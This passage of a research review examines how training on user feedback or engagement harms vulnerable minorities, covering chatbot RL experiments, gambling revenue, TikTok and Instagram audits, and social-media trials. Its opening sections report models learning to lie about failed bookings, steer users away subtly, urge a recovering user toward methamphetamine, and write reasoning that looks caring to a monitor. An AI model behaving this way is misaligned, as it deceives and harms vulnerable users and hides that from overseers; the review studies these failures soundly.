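The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this subtler behaviour, even though the researchers had explained in its instructions that users couldn't see the failed tool call. In the therapy setting,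 it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a dependable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. One simulated user was a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine. When his profile made him dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that a small dose would help him keep his job. When the researchers instead made him open to alternatives, it reasoned that he needed to understand the dangers of relapse. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply, but a monitor checking it for open ill will would usually have found expressions of concern for the user.

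### What simulated users can establish

Language models played all the users in these experiments, and a model playing a gullible person may reward replies that real gullible people would not. Some of the settings are also contrived, because the booking tool always fails and users in the action-advice setting enjoy the harmful thing they try.

Williams and colleagues concede this but reply that they set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. That only requires a small share of real users to sometimes reward bad replies. People like to hear agreement, they rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and they can't see everything the chatbot did. The paper also cites a study with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. A model can exploit a user's particular weaknesses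 when it has access to that user's history, but it usually has no such information about the paid evaluator who will rate it.

This is a good argument that gameable users exist, but it is less persuasive about how strongly real feedback would lead a model to target them. The simulated users rated every conversation, and the cues in their profiles matched their ratings by design. Real users rate few conversations, and a gullible person may rate most replies much as anyone else would. That would make a 2% minority harder to find, though a service with millions of users also has far more data than the researchers did. The experiments give developers good reason to test for targeting, but they don't measure how common it is in deployed chatbots. Williams and colleagues do point out that some notorious cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people came from platforms known to train on user feedback.

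### When safety training holds

Williams and colleagues concentrated on a few models. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained eleven models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on versions of the therapy, advice and political settings. Half of their simulated users were gameable. During training, the model writes five replies to the same message, and those rated higher than the others are reinforced. The model can learn a harmful reply only if it produces one, so safety training can protect users by making such replies rare.

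The researchers scored how far each reply encouraged harm or, in the political setting, took the user's side, then compared the scores for gameable and ordinary users. Larger models developed smaller gaps between the two groups in the therapy setting (the rank correlation between size and gap was −0.84), but larger gaps in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72). The sample of eleven models is small, and the political result is fragile because leaving out a single model could reduce the correlation to 0.12.

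To find out why the direction reversed, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapy chatbot alone removed the positive link between model size and exploitation. The results came close to those for therapy only after the researchers also described the user's vulnerability in a profile and removed differences in writing style between the groups. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit sign that someone is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing an approval-seeking tone and exploiting it.

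Size alone didn't provide the protection in the therapy setting. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training developed gaps as large as those of the smallest chat models. In the other settings, larger models did worse, but this doesn't show that safety training was the cause.

A developer could not have predicted the outcome from the models' initial behaviour. Three models in the Qwen family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all began the therapy training with no gap, but the 4-billion one later developed a larger gap than the two smaller models in the family. Most safety benchmarks did not help predict such changes. A sycophancy benchmark did predict the gap in the advice setting, where the model had to infer what a user wanted to hear from her tone.

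If these results carry over to larger systems, a company that tests its model as a wellness coach will learn little about how the same model treats a lonely person who uses it as a general assistant. That is far from certain, since leading commercial systems are much larger. The study provides little evidence about very small minorities, because each model trained on 600 messages, of which only 12 would have come from gameable users at a 2% share. When the researchers asked a different language model to predict the users' ratings, its answers correlated only moderately with the original ratings, at 0.57, so what a gameable user would like is partly guesswork.

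### Obsession and enjoyment in a feed

Targeting is built into a feed, because it ranks items separately for each user. It can show one person a stream of posts that would drive everyone else away, and do so without lowering average engagement.

*Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025) presents an account by Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral researcher at Cornell University, of how optimizing for engagement could harm people. Someone obsessed with food or exercise reacts more strongly to posts about it than someone who merely enjoys the subject. The platform records the reactions but not the reasons for them, so its system treats obsession as an especially strong preference and supplies more of the same. The extra posts feed the obsession, which produces still more engagement, a result Firullo calls a "cursed equilibrium".

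She became interested in the problem when she had an eating disorder and Instagram kept showing her recipes and exercise videos when she wanted entertainment. As with the dieting videos that Nyhan and colleagues describe, the harm came from the accumulation of posts, so moderators would have had no reason to remove any single one. She thinks something similar can happen without obsession, as when a cancer patient looking for distraction gets advertisements for cancer treatments.

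The interview contains no data on how often this happens, or on whether obsessive users send stronger signals. The hypothesis is plausible for any feed that ranks by predicted engagement. Firullo's diagnosis is more doubtful. She blames algorithms that aren't sophisticated enough to recognize vulnerable users, and she expects platforms to benefit from improving the algorithms because happy users come back.

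The chatbot experiments suggest that recognizing vulnerable users could increase the harm to them. The model in the therapy setting learned to distinguish gameable users from the rest, and it used the distinction to win more approval from the gameable ones. A feed that could detect a user's eating disorder but still ranked by engagement would be better able to predict what would keep that user watching. To protect the user, the platform would also have to change the feed's objective.

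Whether happy users are worth more to a firm depends partly on whether it averages across users or totals their viewing time or revenue. A per-user average gives a 2% minority a weight of 2%. Total viewing time gives more weight to people who watch more. If 2% of users watch for five hours a day and everyone else watches for one, that 2% account for about 9% of the viewing and a similar share of the log that trains the next model. A minority's share of revenue can be far greater.

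### Who pays for online gambling

Gambling firms record every bet, so researchers can measure how much revenue comes from how few people. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, obtained a year of records for 139,152 British accounts at seven large operators. They ranked customers by the amount they staked and calculated how much of the operators' net revenue, meaning stakes minus winnings paid out, came from each group:

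| Customers, ranked by amount staked | Share of net revenue |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37.4% |
| Top 5% | 66.9% |
| Top 20% | 89.2% |
| Bottom 50% | 0.5% |

In virtual casino games, the top 1% of customers supplied almost 60% of revenue. For comparison, Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top fifth of customers supplied 67% of sales on average.

With revenue this concentrated, a firm can profit from a change that most of its customers hate. Suppose a new design raises net revenue from the top 1% of customers by a tenth and drives away the entire bottom half. The first effect adds 3.7% to revenue and the second removes 0.5%, for a net gain of 3.2%. The design would win an A/B test judged on revenue but do very badly in one judged on the number of returning customers.

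Heavy gamblers are not necessarily in trouble. Everyone in the top 1% staked more than £70,000 in the year, and Forrest and McHale estimate that a typical loss was a few thousand pounds. Some people can afford that, but account records don't show which ones. *Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023) reviews several studies that also used questionnaires to screen for gambling problems. In a Finnish survey, the 2.8% of gamblers with a gambling problem accounted for 18.8% of spending. Only 29% of the biggest spenders had a problem, and just under half of those with a problem were among the biggest spenders. Another study, which matched customers' accounts to their questionnaire answers, attributed more than 70% of online casino revenue to people with gambling problems.

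Much of the difference probably comes from the type of gambling. CT Mirror (2024) reports that, in a study of legal gambling in Connecticut, problem and at-risk gamblers made up fewer than 7% of residents but supplied nearly 71% of revenue. According to Vixio, which covers gambling regulation, the 1.8% of people with gambling problems supplied 12.4% of lottery revenue but more than half of sports betting revenue.

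None of this shows that an operator trained a system on revenue or caused anyone's gambling problem. People who lose control of their gambling will spend heavily however an operator designs its site. But a system trained to raise sports-betting revenue in Connecticut would have more to gain from that 1.8% than from all other residents combined.

### What subgroup measurement would need

A firm has to measure something other than its target to find this kind of harm, because the target alone may make the harmed users look like its greatest successes. The 20 gameable users look that way in the ratings, as heavy gamblers do in the financial accounts.

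Protecting vulnerable users also requires identifying them, and behaviour can be a poor guide. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* compared the accounts of 945 online casino players with their answers to a standard questionnaire on gambling harm. The 248 who scored as problem gamblers deposited less money than the others, so an operator watching only for big spenders would have missed many of them. Some may also have been gambling elsewhere, which a single firm's records can't show. Zendle and Newall (2024) avoided that limitation by asking people to share their bank records and answer the questionnaire. In *Scaling Up the Evidence*, Murphy and Muggleton (2025) regard bank data as more complete and objective than surveys or operators' accounts.

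Feeds and chatbots have no equivalent of a bank statement, so their makers would have to ask users' permission to link their usage logs to a health questionnaire or other outside evidence. They could not rely on whoever answered a survey. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* warns that population surveys probably miss many heavy gamblers, and that those who respond typically underestimate their losses.

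A firm needs far fewer people to detect harm to a vulnerable group if it can identify the group beforehand. If harmful replies lowered the well-being of gameable users by 0.5 SD, which is a large effect, the average across all users would fall by only 0.01 SD. A firm would need about 157,000 questionnaire respondents in each arm of a trial to detect that reliably. If it studied only gameable users, it would need just 63 per arm, and it could find them by screening about 3,150 people per arm. That is a small number for an ordinary A/B test, provided the firm knows what to screen for.

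A developer may not know what to look for, as the experiment with favourite colours shows. It can still give the old and new versions of a model the same real messages and read the replies that changed most, however few there are. It can also change one detail of a user's profile at a time and see whether the advice changes. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious replies to the kinds of message used in training. Outside testers usually don't have those messages, so the developer would have to inspect the replies itself or give testers access to the messages.

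A search across many groups will produce false alarms. If a firm checks 100 groups that a change has not affected, about five will appear affected at the usual 5% threshold, so the firm needs to repeat any worrying result with new users. The search also relies on records of which people are easily led. The firm would have to keep these records out of the training data, because they would help a system trained to win those people's approval.

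## What engagement-ranked feeds show to children and distressed users

Few outsiders can read a platform's logs or alter its ranking, so most of what they know about what feeds show vulnerable users comes from recording what appears on the screen. If a depressed teenager's feed is full of depressing videos, the ranking may have put them there unprompted, she may have searched for them, or the ranking may have built on an interest she showed. If she searched for them, the platform could change its search results, but if the ranking supplied or multiplied them, the training target itself may be the problem.

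### From a pause to a stream of similar videos

TikTok's "For You" feed plays recommended videos one after another, mostly by people the viewer doesn't know. Suppose a 13-year-old opens a new account and stops at a video of a girl crying in her bedroom.

1. TikTok knows almost nothing about her yet, so it starts with a general mix, which may include a few sad videos.
2. She watches the crying girl for half a minute and swipes past the next few videos after a second or two. The log records how long she stayed but not why.
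3. Other viewers who stayed on this video tended to stay on others like it, so the model raises her predicted viewing time for such videos.
4. The feed shows her more of them. She now has more opportunities to stop at a sad video and fewer to show an interest in anything else, which tilts the next predictions further.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues, 2025) notes that lingering can be enough to lead users into harmful material. A user who lingers on a dieting video, for example, can be led there without liking, following or searching for anything, or even enjoying what she sees.

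TikTok's feed also adapts to users quickly. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which TikTok amplified videos matching an account's interests within about 200 recommendations. The median user, who watches roughly 90 videos a day, would reach that number in little more than two days.

A rough calculation shows how far the loop could go unchecked. Suppose 5% of the videos are sad, and the viewer spends 32 seconds on each of those and 7 on each of the others. If the feed chose each new batch in proportion to the time she spent on each subject in the last one, sad videos would make up 19% of the second batch, 52% of the third and 83% of the fourth. TikTok's actual rule is more complicated, so researchers have to test how its feed behaves.

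### Amnesty's 13-year-olds

Most of these tests are sock-puppet audits, in which researchers open accounts under invented identities, make them behave in a fixed way and record what the platform shows each account. Amnesty International ran two on TikTok.

Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) used 40 automated accounts with a stated age of 13, half in the United States and half in Kenya, but analysed only 11 of the Kenyan ones. Each account ran for just under an hour a day for ten days. Four scripts simulated different levels of interest in mental health by having accounts rewatch videos with certain terms or hashtags. Reviewers checked 540 videos from a sample of the accounts and judged 17% of those from the first hour potentially harmful, compared with 44% of those from the tenth. If they checked the same number of videos from each hour, each percentage is based on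 only about 54 videos.

After five to six hours, nearly half the videos shown to accounts scripted to show an interest in mental health were potentially harmful. These accounts received about ten times the volume of such videos that accounts without that interest did. All the accounts had the same stated age, so the difference points to TikTok's response to what they watched.

The feed changed faster when researchers rewatched videos manually. In the Philippines, 58% of recommendations from the twelfth minute onward were about anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicide and were classed as potentially harmful. The Kenyan feed changed most slowly, but after 20 minutes 72% of its videos were related to mental health struggles.

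Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) repeated the exercise in France with three manually operated accounts, again with the age set to 13. All three received sad videos within five minutes, before the researcher had signalled any preference. After 15 to 20 minutes of rewatching, the feeds consisted almost entirely of mental health videos, up to half of them sad or depressive. Within 45 minutes, two accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts, and the third received them in under three hours.

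The researchers then copied portions of one account's viewing history to automated accounts and collected 402 new recommendations for each portion. Sad videos made up almost 13% of the recommendations when they were 4.9% of the history, and 16% when they were 7.6%. Amnesty interprets this as TikTok more than doubling the share of sad content. That probably overstates the effect of the sad videos themselves, because the original account had also rewatched other mental health videos, which could have brought in sad ones too, and new accounts get some sad videos anyway. Between these two cases, the share of sad videos rose by about three percentage points in both the history and the recommendations. Recommendations of self-harm videos responded less strongly.

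TikTok rejects such findings. When the European Commission reached a similar preliminary view in November 2026, the company called its statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*

### Same searches, different viewing

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles, is the strongest audit of how TikTok's feed responds to viewing time. The researchers opened 30 new accounts and ran them for the first week of January 2026, collecting 8,727 videos. The accounts searched only on the first day, half using phrases that expressed distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half using phrases that sought help, such as "mental health advice".

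Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day while a language model flagged the ones about mental health. The researchers assigned five accounts from each search group to each of three ways of watching. The accounts liked and followed nothing, so viewing time was the only signal that differed after the searches.

| Viewing after the search | Share about mental health | Potentially harmful, distress search | Potentially harmful, help search |
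|---|---|---|---|
| 25 extra seconds on mental health videos | 45% | 27% | 18% |
| 6–8 seconds on every video | 16–20% | 19% | 13% |
| 25 extra seconds on everything else | 11–13% | 12% | 9% |

An account's searches hardly affected how much mental health material it received. Accounts that had asked for help got more supportive videos and fewer harmful ones, but the harmful ones did not stop. Viewing behaviour had a much larger effect on the amount. In the feeds of accounts that lingered on mental health videos, the share of such videos rose over several days and then levelled off at under half. That is well below the 83% in the calculation above, so something in TikTok's system or its supply of videos limited the repetition.

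Jamie and colleagues also conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on a feed, since even accounts that avoided mental health videos kept receiving some. Their accuracy check casts doubt on this. When a person reviewed 100 videos, only 63% of those the language model had flagged were really about mental health. If that rate held for all the videos, the model would have wrongly flagged about 11% of the unrelated ones. A feed with no mental health videos would then still have appeared to contain about 11%, roughly the share measured for the avoiding accounts. The main result holds, because the share for the lingering accounts is still nearly 40% after the same correction.

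The percentages of harmful videos are less reliable. Elsewhere the paper reports that about 42% of the videos in the lingering accounts' feeds were harmful, which is incompatible with the 18% and 27% in the table because the feed supplied about 95% of the videos. The labels may also miss context, since the model assigned them from text and descriptions and they agreed only moderately with the human reviewer's labels. The paper doesn't give the accounts' stated ages, so it is evidence about distressed users in general rather than about children.

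### What a stated age changes

Saffari and Pierri (2026) audited TikTok in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, with age as the main variable. They ran accounts with ages set to 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden, three for each combination of age and country, and collected 36,971 videos. A language model labelled a sample of about 6,000. Their broad definition of harm covered sexually suggestive videos, gambling and alcohol as well as self-harm and eating disorders.

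In feeds that the accounts only scrolled through, between 24% and 28% of the videos shown to 13-year-olds counted as harmful. The share varied little with age in France, but at age 19 it reached 38% in Sweden and 49% in Italy. In those two countries, the youngest accounts received less of the material that TikTok restricts to adults. In Sweden, it made up 9% of videos at age 13 and 25% at age 40. But the youngest accounts received no less of the material that TikTok bans for everyone, which made up 15% of the Swedish 13-year-olds' videos. The age setting seems to filter some adult content without compensating for failures in general moderation.

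The accounts also searched for 21 terms such as "blood", "casino" and "lose weight". Between 35% and 56% of the results counted as harmful, but when the accounts went back to scrolling, their feeds had changed little. Saffari and Pierri conclude that search, rather than amplification by the recommender, was the main route to harmful videos in their audit. This result was likely because the accounts were scripted to wait no more than a second between scrolls, which gave TikTok almost no viewing time to learn from. The accounts in Jamie and colleagues' audit watched 14 search results for 10 to 15 seconds each, and some continued to linger on videos afterwards. The two audits are compatible if a search alone changes the feed little but later viewing changes it a lot.

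The labels are uncertain here too. The language model's agreement with human reviewers was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is enough to detect large differences but not to give a precise rate.

### What a scripted account leaves out

Scripting an account lets researchers change one behaviour and hold the rest constant, which they can't do with a real child. They can also expose the account to material that an ethics committee would not let them show a 13-year-old. Such an audit can establish how a feed responds to a given behaviour.

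Tests with automated accounts can't establish how many children behave as those accounts do. A script rewatches every sad video for an hour, while a child gets bored, laughs at something, messages a friend or puts the phone down. Saffari and Pierri therefore regard their results as upper bounds on what real users see. But real exposure could also be higher than in the tests, because real users like, save and repost videos, and Amnesty International points out that its automated accounts did none of these.

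The measurements also have weaknesses. Adults decide what is harmful to a teenager, and the audits use different definitions, so their percentages aren't comparable. Mosnar and colleagues found that TikTok audits reproduce poorly and quickly go out of date.

Detailed figures from a real child's account are rare. The inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, examined 16,000 Instagram posts she had viewed in her last six months. Roughly 13% related to suicide, depression or self-harm, according to Amnesty International. That share is smaller than in many of the scripted tests, but it amounts to more than 2,000 posts, or about eleven a day. The percentage alone doesn't show how many she found by searching and how many Instagram chose for her.

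### What Instagram showed teenagers who disliked their bodies

Meta, which owns Instagram, can compare what many real users saw with how they felt, and did so in an internal study that Reuters described in October 2025. Deccan Chronicle carried the story as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then reviewed samples of what those teenagers had seen over three months.

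Posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types or dealt with disordered eating made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. A wider group of sensitive posts, including risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering, made up 27% of what the 223 saw and 13.6% of what the others saw. If both groups viewed the same number of posts per person, the 223 received about 43% of all the body-focused posts, though they were 19% of the sample. The average share of such posts across all the teenagers would have been only 4.7%.

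Meta's researchers wrote that they couldn't establish the direction of causation, because teenagers who felt bad about themselves might have sought out the posts. Their caution is justified, but the posts may also have caused the bad feelings, since the survey asked how teenagers felt after using Instagram. The published account doesn't separate posts that Instagram recommended from those that the teenagers searched for or followed. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the study showed the company's commitment to improving its products, and that since July 2025 it had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers.

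The study also found that Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive posts that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta had built the tools to catch posts that broke its rules, and most of the sensitive posts did not.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

An earlier internal survey covered a wider range of problems. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later consulted for Instagram, drew public attention to it. Instagram's *Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) Survey*, a set of slides made public through a court filing in January 2024, describes how the company asked a random sample of users in the summer of 2021 about five of 22 problems each, such as bullying, unwanted nudity and feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts.

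Just over half of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about in the previous week. Respondents aged 13 to 15 had the highest rates of any age group for eight of the 22 problems. In that age group, 27.4% of girls had felt worse about themselves because of others' posts, compared with 14.6% of boys. Instagram knew the ages only of respondents who finished the survey, about two-thirds of the total.

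More of the results came out in February 2026, when parts of a deposition by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, were released in a federal lawsuit in California. Claims Journal (2026) reports that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen nudity or sexual images that they didn't want to see. About 8% of that age group had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to, according to Shepparton News. Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", and Stone stressed that the figure on explicit images came from a survey, not a review of posts.

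People do misremember what they saw and when, but only the user can say whether an image was unwanted, and tools that look for rule-breaking would miss much of what upsets teenagers. Mosseri's more relevant point is that most explicit images arrived in private messages, which the feed's ranking doesn't choose. The nudity figure is therefore weak evidence about recommendations. Respondents more often saw self-harm content in the public parts of Instagram. Of those of all ages who had seen it in the past week, 31.9% had seen it in the main feed or in stories, the short-lived posts that appear above the feed. That content could still have come from accounts they followed rather than from recommendations.

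### Where British pupils see it

Molly Rose Foundation's *Children’s exposure to suicide, self-harm, and eating disorder content on social media* (2026) surveyed 1,825 pupils aged 13 to 17 in class at 21 British schools in April and May 2026, asking where they had come across this content. The foundation, a charity named after Molly Russell, campaigns for stricter regulation.

In the previous week, 34% of the children had seen at least one type of high-risk post, such as one that promoted suicide or made self-harm look appealing. The figure was 57% among children with low well-being and 15% among those with high well-being. As in Meta's study, the most vulnerable users saw the most of this content, and it is equally unclear whether seeing it lowered their well-being or low well-being led them to see more of it.

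Depending on the subject, 59% to 62% of pupils who had seen relevant posts had seen some in feeds of suggested content, 20% to 34% had seen some in user comments, and only 7% to 13% had found some by searching. Pupils could choose several answers. The charity concludes that recommender systems are the main source of exposure to harmful content. But the question covered everything pupils had seen on each subject, including healthy recipes and advice on recovering from suicidal thoughts, so high-risk posts may reach children by a different mix of routes.

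Still, few pupils remembered searching, even for posts about dieting and fitness, which many people look up without embarrassment. Deliberate searching therefore probably doesn't account for most of what they see, though they could still be seeking posts in less obvious ways, such as stopping whenever one appears.

### Younger children and YouTube

There is much less evidence about children under 13, whom most platforms officially exclude. Test accounts usually list an age of 13 or older, and a younger child who has lied about her age may have an account that lists her as 18.

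*Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) compared accounts with ages set to 13 and 18 on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, using 3,000 videos assessed by hand. On YouTube, 15% of the short videos recommended to the younger accounts during passive scrolling were harmful, compared with about 8% for the older accounts, and the first harmful video appeared after about three minutes on average. The study covered ten combinations of platform, age and browsing style, with 300 videos in each, so quirks of individual accounts could explain part of the gap. The researchers chose YouTube's least restrictive parental settings for the child accounts, so the result applies to children whose parents leave the controls loose, not to those on supervised accounts.

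Eltaher and colleagues cite work on toddlers by Papadamou and colleagues, who followed YouTube's recommendations from child-friendly videos and found a 3.5% chance of reaching an inappropriate video within ten steps. A toddler who followed one such run of recommendations every day would have about an even chance of seeing an inappropriate video within three weeks, if each day's risk were independent. The study measured where recommendations can lead, and it doesn't show that YouTube had detected and exploited a particular toddler's interest.

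None of these audits measures how often recommender systems show young children AI-generated videos. Eltaher and colleagues count AI-generated media as harmful only when it is misinformation, such as deepfakes. A low-effort AI-generated cartoon with no violent or sexual content would be harmless under most of the definitions, however many a four-year-old watched in a row.

### Telling ranking from seeking

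The experiment by Jamie and colleagues is the best test of the three explanations because it assigned both the searches and the viewing. Accounts that had made the same searches ended the week with very different feeds, so the searches alone can't explain the result. Extra seconds of viewing led the ranking to show several times as much mental health material. The user still contributes those seconds, which supports the explanation that combines interest and ranking. But stopping for half a minute is a much weaker request than typing a search, and a distressed person may not intend it as a request at all.

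Amnesty International's comparison of interested and uninterested accounts supports the same conclusion, with less control over the details. In Saffari and Pierri's study, accounts that only scrolled received some harmful material after showing hardly any interest in it, and the searches showed how much a user can find on purpose. Neither result shows how scrolling and searching combine in a real teenager's week.

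Meta's study and the school survey cover real teenagers, but they can't separate the ranking's contribution from the user's. To do that, a platform would have to randomly assign consenting teenagers to its usual ranking or to one that ignored viewing time, then compare what the most dissatisfied among them saw. Instagram already had much of what this requires in 2021, when it gave its survey to both ordinary users and a comparison group without its well-being teams' latest changes. It found that the changes had reduced reports of disturbing violent images. The same method would work for a change to the ranking.

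## Whether engagement-ranked feeds harm young people

Researchers outside the platforms have rarely been able to change what a feed is trained on and measure the effect on young users. They have mostly varied or recorded how much people use social media. Some paid volunteers to stay off it for a few weeks, others followed heavy and light users for years, and since December 2025 several teams have tracked the effects of Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s.

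### Paying adults to log off

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivation raised their subjective well-being. They spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone, and they knew less about the news. They continued to use Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

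Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* reports that the payment people would accept to stay off Facebook fell by 14% after four weeks without it. This bears on the claim that the time people spend on a product shows how much they value it. If people want a product less after going without it, some of their earlier use probably came from habit or from misjudging what life without it would be like. But the drop was small enough that they still placed most of the original value on Facebook.

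A second pair of trials, run before the 2020 presidential election, was far larger, with about 35,000 participants (PetaPixel, *Stanford Paid 35,000 People*, 2025). In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared people who deactivated an account for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved them by 0.041 SD.

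The comparison group also had a week off Facebook, so any lasting benefit from that week would make the measured gain too small. But leaving Facebook may help more than usual in the weeks before a bitter election, so the result may not hold in a quieter year.

The Facebook gain came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram gain from women under 25. If, for example, those women made up a quarter of the Instagram sample and nobody else gained, their improvement would have been about 0.16 SD. Allcott and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so the pattern may be due to chance. It still suggests that the youngest women on Instagram are the group to study next. Girls too young to take part may resemble these women more than they resemble the average participant.

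### A month of restrictions for British teenagers

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the research company Savanta to try three restrictions on 13- to 17-year-olds in May 2026. Savanta interviewed 309 young people and their parents beforehand and again in June. The restrictions applied to Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit, but WhatsApp and YouTube stayed available. DSIT's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes the results:

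| Restriction | Benefits that families reported | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day on each app | More deliberate use, better focus | Lowest compliance; the limit cut conversations short |
| No access from 9pm to 7am | The most consistent improvement in sleep | Heavier use just before and after the curfew |
| All six apps removed | Better concentration, more family time | Greatest loss of contact with friends; a first week that some parents compared to withdrawal |

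The curfew is the most interesting of these because it left daytime and evening use largely unchanged. If families' accounts are right, teenagers slept better without cutting their total use by much, so counting minutes would hardly have shown the change.

These are impressions, and DSIT presents them as such. Savanta took preferences into account when it assigned the groups, so the groups may have differed from the start. Some participants who couldn't keep to their restriction followed a different one, and Savanta didn't monitor anyone's phone. The month also included a school holiday with good weather, which could have improved participants' moods.

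A stronger test is under way in Bradford, where the research programme Born in Bradford is leading a randomized trial in schools. It restricts social media for entire classes, so that no child has to give it up alone. The trial's results were not yet available when DSIT published its study in July 2026.

### The dispute over small effects

The mental health of American teenagers has worsened since about 2012. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others blame smartphones and social media for much of the decline. Sceptics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers reply that the measured effects are far too small to account for it. Felton (2026) sets out their reasoning in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*. If social media were the main cause, people who gave it up should feel much better, but sceptics see only small short-term gains in many trials, including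 those by Thai and colleagues and by Burnell and colleagues. The association that Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in survey data in 2019 is similarly weak. Sceptics conclude that other causes must explain most of the decline.

This is a good argument against inferring from a rise in phone use and a rise in depression that one caused the other. Two kinds of study with different weaknesses both point to small effects. Economic conditions are a rival explanation, and Felton, who defends the social media hypothesis against this criticism, accepts that they have plausibly harmed teenagers as well.

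Felton objects that the trials don't test the claim made by Haidt and other critics of social media, which is about what happens when children start using it. Most trials ask established users to stop, typically for one to three weeks, and the participants are usually adults. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may keep the habit through three weeks away from them. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports Australian research suggesting that the age at which children start may matter as much as restricting their access, which would be hard to discover by asking adults to stop.

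Felton's most important point is that when a trial takes one person off a platform, her friends stay on it. Suppose leaving Instagram reduces a girl's distress by 0.15 SD because she stops comparing herself with others, but adds 0.10 SD because her friends still make their plans there. The trial would record an improvement of only 0.05 SD. If all her classmates left together, they would make their plans elsewhere and she would get the full 0.15 SD benefit. Social media can also affect people who don't use it, for instance when friends show them posts or when a friend's low mood spreads. People who quit and people who carry on are both exposed to that harm, so comparing them can't reveal it.

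Each of these points could also mean that the trials overstate the harm. Felton grants that the relief of quitting may wear off, in which case a longer trial would find a smaller benefit. A boy who knows other gay teenagers only online might lose little by taking a short break but a great deal if they all quit too. So the objections show that the real harm could be large even if trials find small effects, but they give no evidence that it is. Felton recommends assigning whole groups, such as schools, to use social media or not, which is roughly what the Bradford trial does.

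Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch separately dispute the word "small" for some of the trial results, and Felton takes no side on that. If 10% of teenagers had depression scores above the level at which a doctor would be concerned, and everyone's score rose by 0.05 SD, that share would become about 10.9%, or nine more teenagers in every thousand. A health service would notice such a change, though no family could. An average rise of 0.05 SD could also mean a rise of 0.5 SD for one user in ten and no change for the rest.

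### Minutes and compulsion

Observational studies can cover the years of adolescence that trials miss, but those that measure total screen time give mixed results. *Excessive Screen Time Among U.S. High School Students* notes that associations with poor mental health are often weak to modest and sometimes not significant. It also notes that total screen time combines gaming, video, chatting and reading. *Reciprocal Relationships between Trajectories of Depressive Symptoms and Screen Media Use* grouped adolescents by whether their depressive symptoms stayed low, rose or fell, and found no substantial evidence that these symptoms and screen use were linked over the years.

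The type of use seems to matter more. *Trajectories of Screen Time across Adolescence* sorted young people into five groups by how their habits developed and compared the groups at age 20, adjusting for their initial scores. Those whose chatting and surfing had increased through adolescence were more depressed than low or moderate users and had the highest anxiety of any group. But something else that changed during those years, such as a falling-out with friends, could have increased both their time online and their distress.

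Studies of compulsive use find stronger associations. Compulsive use is use that a person tries and fails to control, or that displaces sleep, school or relationships. Researchers usually measure it by asking about those problems, and sometimes also count hours of use. The review *The Relationship Between Excessive Screen Time, Self‐Harm, and Suicidal Behavior in Adolescents* summarizes a survey by Zhang and colleagues of 39,731 adolescents, with an average age of 13, who completed a Chinese internet addiction scale. The odds of suicidal thoughts were 1.93 times as high among those with problematic internet use. For example, if 15% of the other adolescents had such thoughts, about 25% of the problematic users would.

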